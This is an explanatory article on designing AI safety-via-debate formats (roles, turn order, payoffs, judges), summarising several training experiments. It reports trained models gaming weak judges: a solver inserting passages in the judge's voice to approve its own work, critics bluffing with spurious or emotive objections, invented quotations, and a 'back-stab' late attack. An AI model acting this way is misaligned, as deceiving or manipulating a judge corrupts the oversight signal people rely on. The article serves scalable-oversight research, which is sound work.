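# Debate format design: turns, moves, penalties and the role of the judge

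## What a debate format specifies

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions that their overseers cannot answer or check alone. Two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge's verdict is their training reward. Researchers class it as a method of "scalable oversight", which aims to let a weaker supervisor give accurate training signals to a stronger system. The format of a debate (many papers say "protocol") is the full set of rules for who argues for what, who speaks when, which moves are legal, how the judge decides and how each debater is rewarded. Training strengthens whatever wins under those rules, so if bluffing wins, the debaters will learn to bluff.

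### The 2018 game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate for tasks that people can neither demonstrate nor judge unaided. People can demonstrate some tasks for a system to copy, and they can judge others that they can't perform, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. But some answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out those flaws, but its criticisms may also be flawed, and so may any criticisms of them. In a debate, the systems continue this exchange until they reach a point that the judge can settle.

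The game runs as follows. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Game theorists call this zero-sum. Later experiments often use the nearly identical constant-sum version: Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, pay one debater the share *r* of judge votes in its favour and the other 1 − *r*. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward.)

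Irving and his co-authors illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Strong debaters pick out the one line of argument that decides the question, so they don't list all the merits of both places. A debater that changes its line of argument concedes. If Alice dropped Alaska halfway through and proposed Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali would already have beaten her original answer.

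Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim, true in some settings and perhaps false in others. Where it holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither gains by changing strategy alone. The rules don't force either debater to lie, since each chooses its own answer and both may defend the same one. Irving and colleagues worry about people's tendency to accept arguments for what they already believe. They also worry that training might go round in circles, with debaters becoming honest, forgetting how to expose lies, and then finding that lying works again.

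### Training, as opposed to discussion

After training, the system can state its answer without a debate. This distinguishes the proposal from the more familiar technique usually called multi-agent debate, in which several models discuss a question to improve one answer. In the usual procedure, described in *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), each model answers, reads the others' answers and revises its own over a few rounds, and then the group votes. The procedure has no outside judge or winner, and it does not train the models.

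Choi and his co-authors also found that discussion adds little. Across seven benchmarks, a single copy of the small model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1%. Five copies averaged 73.8% under the best discussion format and 76.9% when they voted on their first answers. To explain this, the paper offers a mathematical model in which each agent updates by counting its neighbours' answers, which leaves its expected belief in the right answer unchanged from round to round.

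That finding has little bearing on debate as a training game, where a debater gains by exposing its opponent's mistake. This incentive matters more here than whether the models are trained. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes a method that trains models on the outcome of group discussions, but the training signal is the group's consensus, and no adversary is trying to persuade a judge.

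### What a limited judge can settle

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Replace the human judge with a program *H* that can carry out only a modest number of steps ("polynomial" in the size of the question). Alone, it can settle the problems in the class P. If one debater hands it evidence to check, it can settle those in NP: a completed sudoku is easy to check even when it was hard to find. Now add an opponent. Alice wins on question *q* if she has a statement *x* that survives every reply *y* from Bob, or in symbols

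∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for all" and moves the game one level up a hierarchy of harder problem classes. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no limit on time.

Suppose the debate is about how many primes lie below 2⁴⁰, which is about a trillion. That range is too large for the judge to count them. Alice states the total and the number in the lower half of the range, and the number in the upper half follows by subtraction. If her total is false, at least one of the counts for the two halves is false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After forty splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge only has to do some arithmetic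 and one primality test, and if Alice tells the truth throughout, Bob has no winning reply at any step.

Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. It assumes that both sides play perfectly, that the judge never errs on the small steps, and that somebody can work out the number of primes below a trillion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) addresses the last assumption. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one that can use exponentially many. Nobody has proved a comparable theorem about tired human judges. In practice, too, the maximum number of turns can limit which questions a debate can settle.

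### The choices

The instruction "take turns making short statements" is far too loose for a debate format. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues tried free-text debates between people on tricky physics problems and other questions at OpenAI in 2019, and described the results in *Writeup*. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the conversation away from the weak parts of the argument. Able and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate still could not reliably tell who was right, so the team wrote much more detailed rules.

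Other researchers have made these choices differently. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to argue about short stories that the judge could not read. The table lists what any designer must decide, with examples from these projects.

| Choice | What it settles | How designers have set it |
|---|---|---|
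| Sides | Who defends which answer | Irving and colleagues let debaters choose; Arnesen and colleagues assign one right and one wrong answer |
| Turn order | Who speaks when | Alternating statements in the 2018 game; simultaneous speeches in the short-story debates |
| Visibility | What each party can read | The judge sees the whole exchange, or sees a source text only through quotes that the debaters select |
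| Moves | What a turn may contain | Free statements; or, for Barnes and colleagues, arguments of two to four claims, objections, concessions and questions to an earlier copy of the opponent |
| Length | How much a turn may hold | 350 characters per statement in OpenAI's early debates, 250 per argument in the later rules |
| Stopping rule | When the debate ends | After a fixed number of turns, or once no objection remains in dispute |
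| Decision rule | What question the judge answers | Who said the most useful true thing, or whether one final answer is correct |
| Payoffs | What each debater earns | A win or a loss, or a share that follows the judge's confidence |
| Enforcement | What happens when a debater breaks a rule | The judge punishes it, or software deducts reward, as Kenton and colleagues do for overlong critiques |

Changing one row can change what a debater should say. Suppose a coat costs £80 after a 20% discount, and the debate is about its original price. Alice correctly answers £100. Bob must attack her answer, and the judge can multiply but doesn't think to work back from the sale price.

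If Alice gets a reply, Bob can claim that 20% of £80 is £16, so the coat used to cost £96, but Alice can then ask the judge to take 20% off £96. That leaves £76.80, so Bob gains nothing from the bluff. If the format is the same except that Alice gets no reply, the £96 goes unanswered and looks plausible to the judge, so bluffing becomes Bob's best move. Alice's best opening also changes, because she should now use part of it to show that 20% off £100 is £80, a check she could previously have saved for her reply.

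In the 2018 paper's experiment, the judge was a small neural network that guessed a handwritten digit from a few pixels. With six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other trying to mislead the judge. The honest side won 88.9% of six-pixel games when the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance. It won 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit and any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. Making the liar commit clearly helped the honest side, though some of the gap may come from the scoring, since the judge compared two digits in the first version and all ten in the second. The debaters were search programs with full access to the judge, so the experiment tested the game itself but not how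 language models learn to play it.

### Comparisons and substitutes

Experimenters test whether an opponent adds anything by comparing debate with a format that has no opponent. The usual choice is consultancy, which Julian Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023. A single AI argues for an answer, and the judge decides whether to believe it. In the standard version, the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine of their tasks. They warned that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because half of the consultants argue for something false. Debate also helped compared with a judge answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but gave mixed results otherwise.

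Arnesen and colleagues built a tougher comparison, double consultancy, in which the judge reads the case for each answer but neither advocate sees what the other wrote. Double consultancy closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so much of the benefit of debate in that experiment came from hearing both sides, and a smaller part came from rebuttal. However, judge accuracy rose as the debaters became more skilled, with no such trend in the consultancy conditions.

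Debate training normally uses self-play, in which copies of one model take both sides, so the sides are evenly matched and each faces a harder opponent as the other improves. Self-play with large models takes a lot of compute, so researchers sometimes substitute best-of-N, which samples N outputs, scores them all, and keeps the best. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) nest one selection inside another to look for the proposal that holds up best against the most damaging critique. They regard success in such a test as necessary but not sufficient for debate training to work. Best-of-N can only select outputs that the model already produces occasionally, whereas training can gradually make a model produce outputs that it would almost never have produced at the start.

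### Two kinds of accuracy

Judge accuracy is how often the verdict matches the truth. Proposal accuracy is how often the debater who offers an answer (the proposer) is right, whatever the judge decides. When experimenters assign the sides, only judge accuracy is meaningful, because the debaters don't choose what to defend. Arnesen and colleagues therefore report judge accuracy, which rose by four percentage points after debate training. Gould and colleagues let proposers choose their own answers and ultimately care about proposal accuracy, since the proposal is what a user would receive.

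Proposal accuracy and judge accuracy can move in opposite directions. In an invented example with 100 problems, a proposer starts out right on 60. The judge accepts 54 of those and rejects 32 of the 40 wrong answers, for 86 correct verdicts. After training, the proposer is right on 80, but its critic has learned to condemn every answer in the harshest terms. The judge now accepts only 24 of the 80 right answers and rejects all 20 wrong ones, for 44 correct verdicts. Proposal accuracy has risen by 20 points while judge accuracy has fallen from 86% to 44%. The proposer could still learn because a right answer had a 30% chance of acceptance and a wrong answer had none. Judge accuracy can also be high when proposal accuracy is low. If a proposer is always wrong, a judge who rejects every proposal scores 100%.

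### Where training starts and where it goes

The debaters' prompts and the model's initial weights determine how the debaters argue at the start of training. The turn order, what each party sees and the judge's criteria shape how their arguments change, because they determine which statements earn reward at every later step.

The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues supports this. One version of the critic's prompt cast it as an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions, and another asked for the strongest evidence against the solution. By late in training, both critics attacked and nitpicked, because they were rewarded only when the proposer lost. Proposers prompted to give wrong answers also stopped following that instruction and reached roughly the usual peak accuracy. These were mathematics problems, and Kenton and colleagues call prompted misbehaviour a mild test, so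 prompts may well matter more elsewhere. Prompts could determine which of several stable outcomes a run reaches, and they matter a great deal in short runs or in experiments without training. But a word limit that appears only in the prompt affects how a debater behaves at the start, and the debater may stop following it over a long run. If every excess word reduces the reward, the limit helps to shape what the debater learns.

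## Who proposes, who attacks, and what each is paid for

In most debates, somebody is on the wrong side. Suppose the question is what a coat cost before a 20% discount brought it to £80. The correct answer is £100, so a debater defending £96 is wrong but still has turns to use. Which moves earn that debater the most reward depends on the roles. A designer can assign the two answers, let one debater choose, ask both debaters for their own answers, or have one debater answer and the other criticise.

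### Sides assigned in advance

In their 2024 experiment with short stories, Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater a side. The multiple-choice questions came from the QuALITY dataset, and the debater on the wrong side defended the incorrect answer that annotators had marked as most tempting. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the team had fine-tuned on human verdicts. It gave a probability for each answer, and each debater's reward was the final probability for the answer it defended.

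The format gives a debater with the wrong answer a higher reward for making that answer look likely than for admitting it is wrong. Suppose an admission would leave the judge 2% confident in the answer, while a one-sided choice of quotations would leave the judge 35% confident. The debater loses either way, but its reward is 0.02 if it admits the error and 0.35 if it uses the quotations.

The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They first learned to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters, then debated themselves, producing two versions of each speech and learning to favour the one that left the judge more confident in their side at the end. The fully trained model won 67% of its debates against other stages of training, while the model that had only imitated won 31%. Its speeches also contained 96% more quoted words. Consultants, who trained without an opponent,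 quoted 70% less by the end of training, though that trend was noisy. So the debaters learned to quote more evidence even though the format made half of them defend falsehoods.

A likely reason is that the truth is easier to defend. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues used the Elo system from chess to give each model separate skill ratings for arguing correct and incorrect answers. Every model was rated higher when arguing for the correct answer. However, all of these models had been through training that encourages honesty, which may have made them worse at arguing for incorrect answers.

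Assigned sides are convenient for testing judges because the experimenter controls how often each side is right. They are less useful for training a model to answer questions, since the debater never picks an answer and so is never rewarded for picking the right one.

### One debater chooses

Kenton and colleagues introduced open debate in the same study. One debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer it prefers, and the other, the antagonist, argues for the remaining one. The study covered nine tasks with 128 two-option questions each. Some tasks used an article that only the debaters could read, some (the "closed" tasks) had no hidden text, and some included images. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were four models ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

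No debater chose a side in these experiments. The team reused its debates with assigned sides and labelled as protagonist whichever debater was defending the answer the model gives when asked directly. This method shows how judges respond to a model's real mistakes, but not how a debater would argue after choosing its own side.

The protagonist was right on 88% of the article questions, 84% of the closed ones and 71% of those with images. Each question had only two options, so the antagonist was wrong exactly as often as the protagonist was right. An honest antagonist would therefore argue for the wrong answer most of the time and be rewarded for attacking the correct one. An honest protagonist is wrong only by mistake, but it can't switch sides if it notices the mistake during the debate.

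The team compared this with open consultancy, in which a single AI argues for the answer it prefers. Judges were much better at spotting a wrong protagonist than a wrong consultant, and somewhat worse at accepting a right one. On the article questions, judges were more accurate with open consultancy. This is weak evidence in its favour, because a judge who always accepted the consultant's answer would score 88% on those questions. If the verdict is used as a training reward, missed errors do the most damage, because each one rewards the model for a wrong answer.

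### Two rival proposals

In the original 2018 game, both debaters choose an answer. A debater that realises halfway through that its rival is right has no good move. Conceding loses the game, so the reward favours obscuring the rival's case. But the debater chose its own answer, and over many games it can earn more reward by answering correctly from the start.

Researchers have had trouble getting the two sides to engage with each other. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal explain that they abandoned a format with two proposers early on. They had scored each debater only on the quality of its own final answer, so a debater gained nothing by showing that its rival was wrong.

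Rewarding only the better answer would restore the incentive to attack, but if both answers are wrong, one of them still wins. The debaters may also have nothing to argue about. Wells and colleagues trained debaters on competition mathematics in 2026 and found that when two debaters could choose freely, they often gave essentially the same solution, then either agreed or argued over superficial details.

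Asking the judge to compare two answers doesn't help much if nobody criticizes them. In a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge saw two solutions from the same model and rewarded the one it preferred. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. The experiment didn't include a debate, so it doesn't rule out two-proposal debates.

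### A proposer and a critic

When one debater proposes an answer and the other only criticizes it, they always have something definite to dispute. The proposer defends a wrong answer only if it has made a mistake. The critic's position depends on how it is rewarded. If it is rewarded only when the judge rejects the proposal, it is on the wrong side whenever the proposal is right.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines a successful protocol as one in which every equilibrium of the game leads the first debater to answer almost all questions correctly. The definition does not require the second debater to be honest.

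Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind based their 2026 experiment on this format. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. The questions resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition. The team used reference answers to measure accuracy but not to set the debate rewards. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge.

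In the main protocol, called AB, the model plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who reads it and writes a critique within a word limit. Both can reason privately first. The judge reads the question, the solution and the critique, then decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. The team samples that verdict eight times and splits the reward in proportion to the votes, so a six-to-two vote for Alice gives her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The baseline, protocol A, is the same without Bob. Another version, ABA, lets Alice reply. The team also trained Alice alone, using the reference answers to set her reward, to estimate the best result a judge-based method could achieve.

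Accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 74.7% with AB, 72.6% with A and 77.3% with the reference answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between A and the reference answers. The difference between the protocols was clearer later in training. In protocol A, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She had learned to add passages in the voice of the judge or Bob, approving her own work. At 30% of the way through training, she did this about 90% of the time. With AB, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

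To see whether the judge was being fooled, the team tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient between its verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)]

TP counts the right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts, and FN the right answers it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It falls whether the judge becomes too trusting or too harsh. In the invented example of a critic that condemns everything, judge accuracy falls from 86% to 44% and the coefficient from about 0.71 to 0.28. In the experiment, the coefficient declined steadily under protocol A and stayed stable for much longer under AB.

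The difference in peak accuracy is less certain. Kenton and colleagues give a 99.87% probability that AB's peak is higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent. The baseline figure also pools three runs that differed only in their random seeds, while the AB figure pools four that had different word limits or prompts. They trained only one model with the reference answers.

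The team also checked whether self-play was going in circles by matching each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. Bob improved for roughly the first quarter of training and Alice for the first 40%. After that, neither clearly gained on the other, and the team found no obvious cycling.

### When proposals improve and verdicts get worse

Wells and colleagues ran the other 2026 training experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. Its debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, and its judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard set of competition questions. The format, called propose-critique-decide (PCD), has two versions. PCD-2 has a proposal and a critique, and PCD-4 adds a reply from the proposer and a final statement from the critic. Rewards are zero-sum,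 so the critic gains when the judge decides against the proposal.

Proposal accuracy rose during training in both versions. It ended higher than for a proposer trained alone with the same judge, but lower than for one trained on the true answers. The judge got worse. In PCD-4, its verdicts matched the truth much less often after the first 50 or so training steps, mainly because it rejected more correct proposals.

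The transcripts show that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every proposal as incomplete or inadequate, in strong emotive language and with no real flaw to point to. The team calls these spurious critiques. In PCD-4, the critic learned to approve the proposal at first and condemn it in its last turn. The same trend appeared more slowly and less severely in a run with Qwen3-30B as the judge.

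These results come from a single random seed, and the team had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on those for the proposer-only baseline. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues capped its reasoning at 768 tokens, which made the task harder. With fewer mistakes to find, a critic has more incentive to invent some, although neither team tested this explanation. The word limit on Bob also contributed to the contrast between the two experiments. In preliminary runs without the limit, Bob overwhelmed the judge.

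### Why the critic attacks correct answers

Suppose Alice's solution is correct. If Bob confirms it and all eight of the judge's votes go to Alice, his reward is 0. If he complains that the question never said whether the numbers were real or complex, he might get one of the eight votes, for a reward of 0.125. In the DeepMind experiment, training samples several critiques of the same solution and reinforces those with higher rewards. The complaint therefore becomes more common, even though Bob nearly always loses with it.

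More generally, let *a* be the chance that the judge accepts a correct solution after Bob confirms it, and *b* the chance after he attacks it. Bob's expected reward is 1 − *a* for confirming and 1 − *b* for attacking, so attacking is better whenever *b* is lower than *a*, even if attacks sway the judge only occasionally. Attacking is also the better choice when the solution is wrong, so Bob never needs to decide whether Alice is right. Whether her solution is correct matters to him only because a real flaw usually wins more votes than an invented one.

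*b* falls further when the judge relies on the critic. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and his co-authors measured judges' recall, the share of relevant cases they catch. On programming problems with a pair of Qwen models, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Harder questions, which mislead both critic and judge, probably explain some of that drop, but the team suspects that the judges largely accepted the critic's opinion without checking the solution themselves, as they had been told to do.

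Instructions to the critic didn't help in the long run either. Kenton and colleagues found that the "Honest Broker" prompt and the adversarial one led to the same mixture of real objections and nitpicking. Even the adversarial prompt didn't ask the critic to lie. If the critic found no error, it was supposed to point the judge to the part of the solution that most needed checking. The critic often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did.

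Bob learned from the same reward to quibble over wording and to raise some good objections. In one late debate, Alice had to minimise an expression, and her method required a cubic equation with three positive roots, but the condition she used doesn't guarantee three roots. Bob pointed out that at her chosen value the equation has only one real root, and the judge correctly ruled against her.

### Whether the critic's honesty matters

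In a blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues argue that Bob's honesty mostly doesn't matter, because after training they keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare Bob to "a highly motivated defense attorney" who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. Even if he lies, the protocol works as intended as long as Alice learns to give correct answers that survive his attacks. The results of Wells and colleagues partly support this, since their proposers improved while their critics bluffed.

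But if the judge eventually rejected every proposal, right and wrong answers would earn the same reward and the proposer would have nothing to learn from. The DeepMind team saw accuracy collapse in preliminary runs where Bob's critiques had no length limit. In their post, they describe Bob's capital letters and his talk of "catastrophic" flaws as perhaps the most pressing limitation of the work.

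Bob is also the same network as Alice, so training that rewards bluffing in one role changes the weights that produce answers in the other. In the discussion of *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, David Africa, a former competitive debater, raises the related concern that training a model into an aggressive debating persona might "leak bad propensities". The DeepMind experiment measured whether Alice's answers were correct but didn't test whether the finished model had become less honest elsewhere, so it seems premature to treat the critic's lies as harmless. Separate networks for the two roles would reduce the risk but double the memory needed to store the weights.

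### Changing what the critic earns

The simplest change is to let the critic choose whether to support or oppose each proposal, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They paired strong debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. In three of five pairings, judges did significantly better than with a proposer alone. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate at which they rejected right ones stayed about the same. Most of the critics' errors were approvals of wrong answers, and few were invented objections. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

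But these critics were untrained, and the Honest Broker also conceded often before training. The absence of invented objections is therefore weak evidence of how a free critic would behave after thousands of rewarded debates. Elasky himself makes this point in the discussion of *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, where he says that conceding makes no sense in a propose-critique-decide format unless the critic is rewarded for it.

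He and his co-authors outline a payment scheme in the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?*. When the debaters disagree, the winner gains and the loser pays. When they agree, neither earns anything, unless they are both wrong, in which case both pay a penalty. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. A critic facing a correct proposal earns 0 by agreeing. If it attacks, and the judge sides with it with probability *p*, it earns

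*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

on average. Attacking now pays only if the judge falls for it more than half the time. Most of Bob's nitpicks in the DeepMind experiment would have lost him reward under this scheme, because they occasionally won a few votes but rarely a majority. It would do much less against a judge like Llama 3.1 8B, if a harsh enough critique can make that judge reject most correct answers.

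The scheme would also give the proposer a new incentive to be right in a way that looks wrong to the critic, because it earns 0 for a correct answer that the critic confirms and 1 for a correct answer that the critic disputes and the judge upholds. Without an answer key, the judge presumably has to notice when both debaters are wrong, so the debaters could escape a penalty by agreeing on a false answer that the judge also believes. In the constant-sum game, the critic would at least have a reason to object.

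Julian Michael, a co-author of the 2024 training experiment, objected that a critic "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" if it is free to agree and both debaters can see its reasoning. He thinks research on overseeing stronger systems should test the adversarial case. Elasky and his co-authors accept that their version isn't adversarial and plan to train models with both adversarial and non-adversarial rewards.

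Wells and colleagues suggest keeping the contest but penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious. That would make bluffing risky only if the judge could recognise a bluff, and their judge often failed to do so.

The judge could also be allowed to declare a draw, so that a critic with no real objection can avoid a loss. Kenton and colleagues, who give no details of the payoffs, tried this in preliminary runs and found that it did no better than training the proposer alone, and possibly worse. This may be because a draw also lets a proposer with a doubtful answer avoid a loss, which weakens the critic's pressure on the proposer. Runs with a frozen critic did equally badly, which they take as evidence that the critic must train alongside the proposer. That conclusion is tentative, because Gould and colleagues found in their best-of-N experiments that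 a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little.

The most direct remedy is to reward the critic when the judge reaches the correct verdict. Bob would then benefit from supporting Alice when she is right and refuting her when she is wrong. Kenton and colleagues tested this by freezing Alice and training Bob with the reference answers, but he learned slowly. When the team rewarded him only for classifying solutions as good or bad, he learned to do it well, so the difficulty lay in persuading the judge, whose verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. This method also requires reference answers. A developer could train the critic on problems with known answers and hope that its honesty carries over to questions without them, but neither 2026 experiment tested that.

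## Who speaks when, and the advantage of the last word

The critic in a propose-critique format usually speaks last. Wells and colleagues think this order and a reward that always favoured attack both contributed to the spurious critiques in their runs. Speaking order matters in other formats too, because the last speaker can make a claim that nobody will answer.

### What each debater has seen

Kenton and colleagues (2024) distinguish two turn orders by what each debater has read before writing. In a sequential debate, Alice writes first in each round, and Bob reads her new argument before writing his own. In a simultaneous debate, both have read only the arguments from earlier rounds. The judge still has to read one argument first, and in these transcripts it was always Alice's.

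In three sequential rounds, Bob speaks second and can answer all three of Alice's arguments, while Alice can answer only Bob's first two. In three simultaneous rounds, each debater can answer the other's first two arguments, which treats the sides equally but leaves the judge with two unanswered arguments instead of one. A single simultaneous round has no rebuttal and is much the same as double consultancy. The short-story debates of Arnesen and colleagues had two simultaneous turns, so each debater could reply once.

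Bob can gain from going second because he knows what Alice has said, or because she can't answer his final argument. He can also gain if the judge favours whatever it reads last, regardless of when it was written. A change to the format may remove one of these advantages but not the others.

Simultaneous turns also aren't always possible. A critic has to read a solution before criticising it, so a propose-critique debate has to start sequentially, and only its later turns can be simultaneous.

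### Why a critic might save its point

Suppose a critic has two turns, with a reply from the proposer in between. It can raise its objection in the first turn, where the proposer will answer it, or save it for the last. Let *r* be the critic's chance of winning if the objection comes early and the proposer answers, and *u* its chance if the objection comes last and unanswered. A critic with no objection wins with chance *b*, which is 0.2 here. These numbers are invented:

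| | Real flaw | False objection |
|---|---|---|
| Raised early and answered (*r*) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Saved for the last turn (*u*) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Gain from waiting (*u* − *r*) | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The critic does better by waiting whether the objection is real or false, but the benefit is three times as large when it is false. A good answer can refute a false objection but can only make a real one less clear.

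Waiting also gives the critic more incentive to invent an objection. Its chance of winning is 0.2 if it has no objection, 0.3 if it makes a false one early, and 0.6 if it makes a false one late. An expected penalty of 0.2 for bluffing would reduce the value of an early bluff to 0.1, which is worse than having no objection, but a late bluff would still be worth 0.4.

The proposer's incentives also get worse. Suppose the critic finds the real flaw in every wrong proposal and can think of a false objection to every right one. If the critic speaks early, right proposals win 70% of the time and wrong ones 30%. If it waits, the figures are 40% and 20%. The proposer's reward for being right, which is the gap between the two win rates, halves from 40 percentage points to 20. If half of the proposals are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, because it rejects slightly more of the wrong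 proposals but many more of the right ones.

All this depends on *u* being larger than *r*, which may not hold for a real flaw. An obviously feeble answer from the proposer might do more than the objection itself to convince the judge that the flaw is real. The critic would then raise real flaws early and save false objections for the end, and a judge who noticed the pattern could learn to distrust late objections. A judge frozen during training can't learn this, so the designer would have to put it in the judge's instructions.

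### A critic that agreed first

Wells and colleagues found something similar in PCD-4, the four-turn version of propose-critique-decide. The trained critic would first say that the proposal appeared correct, then declare it incorrect, in capital letters, in its final statement. They call this the back-stab strategy. The proposer's only rebuttal came between the two statements, before the critic had raised any objection.

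Agreeing early used up one of the critic's turns on helping its opponent, but it gave the proposer nothing to answer, whereas an early objection would have. That may be why the trick worked. The judge may instead have taken the reversal for an honest change of mind, much as a jury may trust a witness who has previously spoken up for the other side. If so, the trick might have worked even if the proposer had been able to reply. The results don't show which explanation is right.

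The example with *u* and *r* matches two other features of these runs. The judge mostly erred by rejecting correct proposals, and proposals kept improving anyway, as they could if correct answers still won somewhat more often than wrong ones. However, critics also learned to make spurious critiques in PCD-2, where they had only one turn and couldn't save anything for later, so having the last word was apparently enough to make bluffing worthwhile.

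### When the proposer closes

In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, protocol AB ends with Bob's critique, while protocol ABA ends with Alice's rebuttal. In ABA, Alice replies after reading Bob's only turn, so nothing he says goes unanswered. In terms of the example, his chance of winning is always *r*.

The clearest comparison comes from runs with a deliberately weakened judge. The team switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words, so that it would struggle to solve the problems alone. Under AB, Bob mostly bluffed, making up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the question, and he easily swayed the judge. Under ABA, Bob still bluffed and Alice used her rebuttal to accuse him in bold type and capitals, but the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics, and its verdicts were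 more reliable than under AB.

Giving the proposer the last word therefore didn't make the critic honest. This seems to be because an answer weakens a false objection but still leaves it better than no objection. In the invented numbers, the critic wins 30% of the time with a false objection that the proposer answers, and only 20% with no objection.

A proposer who speaks last also has an incentive to defend a wrong answer with claims that the critic can't challenge. If the judge makes a mistake, it will probably be rejecting a correct answer when the critic speaks last and accepting a wrong one when the proposer does. Accepting a wrong answer in training directly rewards the model for being wrong. Alice could also leave a weak step vague in her solution and justify it only in the rebuttal, when Bob can no longer respond. That would be a bad habit to learn, because the developer plans to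 keep only her first turn.

PCD-4 and ABA differed in their models, judges, problems and word limits as well as in who closed, so comparing them is not a controlled test of who should close.

### What untrained debaters can show

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of sequential and simultaneous turns, using models they had not trained to debate. They pointed out that Bob might have an advantage in sequential debates, since he can rebut Alice's final argument and she can't rebut his. But judges were about equally accurate in both formats, and the team concluded that the potential asymmetry was unimportant.

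One problem with this conclusion is that accuracy can hide a bias towards one speaker. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time whichever debater has the correct answer. If a bias then makes the second speaker ten percentage points more likely to win, the judge is right 90% of the time when the second speaker has the correct answer and 70% when the first speaker has it. If each has it half the time, as in this study, average accuracy is still 80%. The bias would show up only in how often each speaker won.

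The other problem is that nobody had rewarded these models for winning. A model that is only prompted to argue for its side will usually begin with its best argument. The critic in PCD-4 learned the odd strategy of agreeing with its opponent and attacking later through repeated reward. Best-of-N sampling might miss this strategy too. In the study's main experiments, the debater model wrote four versions of each argument and picked the most persuasive, which would tend to rule out an opening that concedes the question, even if conceding would help to win the debate later. In the turn-order test, each debater wrote only one version, so there was no selection at all.

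Kenton and colleagues say that their findings apply only to debate without training. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, removing the rebuttals barely changed the judges' verdicts, but Elasky and his co-authors similarly caution against taking this as evidence that rebuttals are useless in training.

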